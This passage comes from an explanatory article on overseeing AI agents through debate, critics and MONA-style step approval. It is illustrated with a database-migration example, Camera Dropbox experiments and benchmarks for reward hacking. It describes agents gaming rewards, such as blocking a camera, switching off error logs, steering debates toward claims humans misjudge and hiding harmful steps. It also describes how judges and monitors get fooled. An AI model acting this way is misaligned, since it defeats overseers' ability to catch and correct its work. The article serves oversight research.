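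The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split. The bound contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. In theory, many small splits are therefore better than a few large ones, but every extra level weakens the training signal.

The guarantee about correct answers applies to an equilibrium in which Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. Two models that learn at the same time may not reach that equilibrium. Even if they do, the guarantee holds on average over questions, so a particular bad answer can still earn a high score.

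An earlier version of the theory defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The protocol also relies on a human to judge the small claims where debates end. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small claim, Alice can steer the debate towards one and collect the largest reward available. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves such systematic errors to future work. An agent that could no longer gain from hiding a flaw in a long argument might learn to end its arguments on claims that people get wrong.

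## Whether the findings carry over to an agent's individual steps

In contest mathematics, a solution is right or wrong as soon as the agent finishes it, but the results of a step in a long task may not appear for weeks. An approver that scores the step before then, as in MONA, has to predict those results, and a critic has to argue about events that haven't happened yet.

### A database migration

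Suppose the coding agent wants to repair the accented names permanently and proposes a database migration, a script that changes how a live database stores its records. The script copies 40 million customer names into a new column that can hold accents, switches the program to that column and deletes the old one. The judge sees the script, a description of the tables, a sample of rows and the agent's reasons for going ahead. A critic that can search the code and run the script on a copy of the database could test some of those reasons.

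| The agent's claim | What the critic can show now if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| No other code in the project reads the old column | The line that reads it |
| The script preserves every name | A name that the script garbles |
| Engineers can undo the change | The command that deletes the only copy of the old data |
| The script will finish in tonight's two-hour quiet period | A trial run that copies only 2,000 rows a second |
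| No outside firm reads the old column | Nothing, without access to other firms' code |
| Customers won't notice the change | Reasons for doubt |
| The new layout will make next year's work easier | Reasons for doubt |

One piece of evidence is enough to refute any of the first three claims. The claim about tonight's quiet period is a forecast, but the critic can refute it too, because 40 million rows at that speed take more than five hours. The claim about outside firms is about the present, but neither side can check it. The critic's access to evidence matters most, and that depends largely but not entirely on whether a claim is about the present or the future.

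For the last two claims, a bad reason for doubt is as easy to write as a good one. For example, the critic can object to any proposal that traffic might double next month. If the judge takes such objections seriously, the agent may learn to propose endless preparation, which leaves the critic little to speculate about. If the judge ignores them, the agent may learn to propose migrations whose faults appear late, such as one that breaks a billing firm's month-end run. The gaming would then have moved from garbled names to broken bills, though nobody has tested either prediction.

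The approver could rely less on forecasts by insisting on steps that engineers can reverse. If the agent has to keep the old column for three months, a wrong guess about the billing firm might disrupt a morning's work, but no data is lost. The critic can also check that the script leaves the column alone.

In one respect, a critic should be better suited to reviewing a migration than to contest mathematics. A single line that garbles customers' names is enough reason to reject a migration, whereas the judge in the DeepMind experiments ruled only on the final answer.

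### Foreseeing the result but not the trick

An approver who forecasts better isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much the approval depends on actual outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. This may rule out too much, so the team expects that overseers should often predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. A riskier option is to leave the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan experiment, traders might notice that a summary hinted at the applicant's nationality and predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

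Filan raised a similar worry with Lindner, that an approver might foresee the payoff from a trick but miss the trick itself, and so approve it. An approver who doesn't foresee the payoff won't reward the trick, and one who sees both will disapprove. Lindner accepted that a prediction market could fail this way but had trouble thinking of a realistic case in which a person would. Filan suggested one, in which the agent hands the job to another optimizer, such as a program or a company, and the approver knows only that the optimizer will meet its targets.

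A critic is also a forecaster that the approver consults, but it is rewarded more when the score is low, so it has a reason to reveal the trick if it notices it. The agent has the opposite incentive. In a rebuttal, it might promise that the migration will cut error reports by 90% and leave out that the new code no longer logs errors about names. The critic then helps only if it notices that this logging is missing.

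### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The only experiment in this area that varies the quality of step-by-step approval uses a toy world. In Camera Dropbox, the third environment in the MONA paper, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game once it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice.

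Farquhar and colleagues computed exact approval from a policy that does the task honestly, then added random noise to imitate a worse forecaster. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps at once to do the task well, and optimizing over enough steps made it cheat again. Even with a lot of noise, some number of steps still gave good performance without cheating.

Real approvers make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moments of play. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability of gaming, and the agent's approval was the difference between them.

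| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data the original team released. With the learned approver, the agent apparently did neither in about 88% of its attempts. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. Strong gaming didn't return with any of the learned approvers, but Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to game. The classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

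Heath did not test critics. The experiment provides very little evidence on whether imperfect approvers stay safe under long training, although it shows why a gaming rate means little without a success rate. The set-up was also easier than approving real migrations, because one of the classifiers had learned what gaming looks like, while an approver of real migrations would have no examples of undiscovered tricks.

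### What happens if critics learn from outcomes

Developers could try to improve a critic's forecasts by telling it how earlier steps turned out. No published experiment seems to have tested this with step-by-step approval, so the suggestion is an inference from how MONA works.

Showing the critic the results of earlier steps should be fairly safe. Suppose the agent has copied the names and now proposes to delete the old column. The error log shows 200 blank names, and the critic points this out. Its criticism lowers the reward for the deletion but doesn't change the reward already given for the copying, so MONA's protection remains.

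Retraining the critic on outcomes could help more. The critic would estimate the probability $p$ that the migration will cause an outage, and later receive a penalty of $(p-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if there was an outage and 0 if there wasn't. If the true chance is 10%, the average penalty is 0.09 for an estimate of 10% and 0.18 for an estimate of 40%. This penalizes exaggeration, which training on the judge's verdict alone does not.

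This would be slow, since some outcomes take a month to appear. The critic would also learn nothing from its most successful bluffs, because when it persuades the judge to reject a good migration, nobody runs the migration and no outcome shows that the critic was wrong. Running a random sample of rejected migrations on a test system would help, though a test system has no real customers or billing firms.

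The danger depends largely on whether the critic learns from runs that human engineers finish or runs that the agent finishes. Suppose developers measure success by how few error reports come in, and the agent can choose between a careful migration and a silent one that also switches off the error log. When engineers take over afterwards, they usually notice and switch the log back on, so the careful migration scores 0.80 on average and the silent one 0.60. When the agent carries on instead, the log stays off and the silent migration scores 0.95. A critic that learns to forecast scores from the agent's own runs will stop flagging the silent migration. Approval then rewards the agent for rigging a later score, which is the incentive that MONA removes.

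Two theorems in the appendix to the MONA paper make this more precise. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$ onwards, and set the approval for an action to

$$r^A(s_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\,[V_\pi(s_{i+1})]$$

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent then earns at least as much measured reward as $\pi$ would. If $\pi$ is the best possible policy by that measure, the MONA agent's policy is too. They use these results to show that MONA needn't make an agent less capable.

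The theorems also suggest that if developers keep replacing $\pi$ with the latest agent, each round of retraining will raise the measured reward or leave it unchanged. This is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that under ideal conditions ends at the policy with the highest measured reward, which is also the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning. If gaming earns the most measured reward, that policy will game approval. Real critics learn imperfectly and still have to persuade a judge, so the drift toward gaming could be slow or incomplete.

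Using outcomes from tasks that people finished is safer but not completely safe. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent could nudge the person into completing a trick without realizing it, much as their loan agent steered a frozen model. Measuring outcomes in a way that later steps can't affect would help more, for instance by comparing stored names with signed contracts. Even then, a critic that learned only which migrations succeed could lead the judge to approve plans that nobody understands.

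### Critics trained on coding tasks since August 2026

Since Kenton and colleagues published their mathematics results, researchers have trained critics on software tasks, where tests provide quick outcomes. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a coder and a critic together. The coder writes eight programs for each task, hidden tests pass or fail each one, and the critic predicts the results and diagnoses failures. The credit that program $i$ receives in training is

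$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is how far its test result lies above the average for the eight, $S_i$ is the same for the critic's score, and $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for those eight programs. If it is zero, the coder learns from the tests alone, and if it is negative, the critic's preferences count in reverse.

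An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of the real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Lite, up from 14.6% with tests alone. Its average across six sets of shorter programming problems rose from 44.9% to 48.3%. The system can also use the critic after training to rank programs and suggest repairs, which may account for some of the gain on GitHub issues.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to judge the whole record of a coding agent's work, rewarding it when its verdict matched the unit test results. This is closer to judging a long task, but the model judges finished work, so it doesn't have to forecast.

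Both projects show that critics can learn from real results on code, but not what happens when there are no tests. Without tests, the method used by Cao and He could not calculate $\rho$. The biographies that Wu and colleagues used are more open-ended, but Wikipedia supplied an answer key for the facts. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run that trains an agent with a critic-assisted judge on long tasks with no answer key.

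### Limits that the DeepMind team acknowledges

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the findings carry over to tasks without checkable answers. For example, two good engineers can disagree about whether a database layout is easy to maintain, and then the critic may have no fact to point to.

Their judge and agent also have similar designs and training data, unlike a person overseeing a far more capable model. The team replies that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the experiment more realistic than it seems.

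They also tested only agents whose prompts told them to mislead, not agents that had learned to deceive. On a long task, unlike a single mathematics problem, a deceptive agent could behave well on steps that a critic can check and save its harmful action for a step whose consequences are hard to foresee. MONA wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues say that it removes the incentive training gives for multi-step gaming, but that a model which had acquired its own character might still attempt it.

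### Measuring gaming without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues suggest training a smaller agent against a smaller judge on such tasks, and using a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training to score the results in place of ground truth. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the stronger judge can miss the same flaws as the weaker one, as happened in the study of reasoning judges.

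Agreement with people on a small sample isn't much reassurance either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched only 51.9%. Wong and colleagues found that coding agents could fool judges with misleading explanations and comments that made a hack look innocent. A stronger judge might catch these tricks, but a developer training the most capable model has no stronger judge to use.

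Developers could instead plant opportunities to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and records whether agents take them. Agents gamed 57.1% of runs overall. A Kimi model gamed 20.8% of all its runs but 46.8% of those in which it engaged with the task, so here too an agent can look well behaved by doing little. Planted shortcuts cover only the kinds of gaming that someone has thought of, and a capable agent might recognize them as a test. *BAITBENCH* also relies on two language models to decide which runs count as gaming.

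Reviewers can instead test the approver by planting flaws in finished work. Suppose they hide 50 flaws among an agent's migrations, and the approver catches 45 of them, along with 90 of the agent's own. If the agent's flaws are as easy to catch as the planted ones, the agent made about 100 and 10 escaped. But training has already discouraged the flaws that this approver catches easily, so the ones the agent still makes may be harder to catch. If the approver catches only 45% of those, the 90 it caught came from a total of 200, and 110 escaped.

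Delayed outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. A developer can count lost names and failed bills three months after each migration. However, rare failures take many cases to measure. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,100 migrations by each agent. Later steps can also cause a failure or hide one, and some of the worst faults may take years to appear. If developers train on these outcomes, the agent has a reason to game them too, and the outcomes stop being an independent check.

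Expert audits can find faults that tests and logs miss, including poor design. Because audits are expensive, auditors can examine only a small sample of steps. If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen steps and finds no faults, the true share of faulty steps is probably below 3%. If the auditor would notice only half of the faults, that limit rises to 6%. Training may also have made the remaining faults harder to notice, as it did for the people who rated programs in the 2024 study of misleading outputs.

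A debate might help the auditors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without relevant expertise to choose between two statements about little-known technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. It did not improve when they heard from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

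Even after the debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time. Professional auditors would know more than these participants, but the debaters in this study hadn't trained to win. A critic that had learned to fabricate quotations for a model judge might also fabricate them for an auditor, so auditors would need to check its claims against the code and records themselves.
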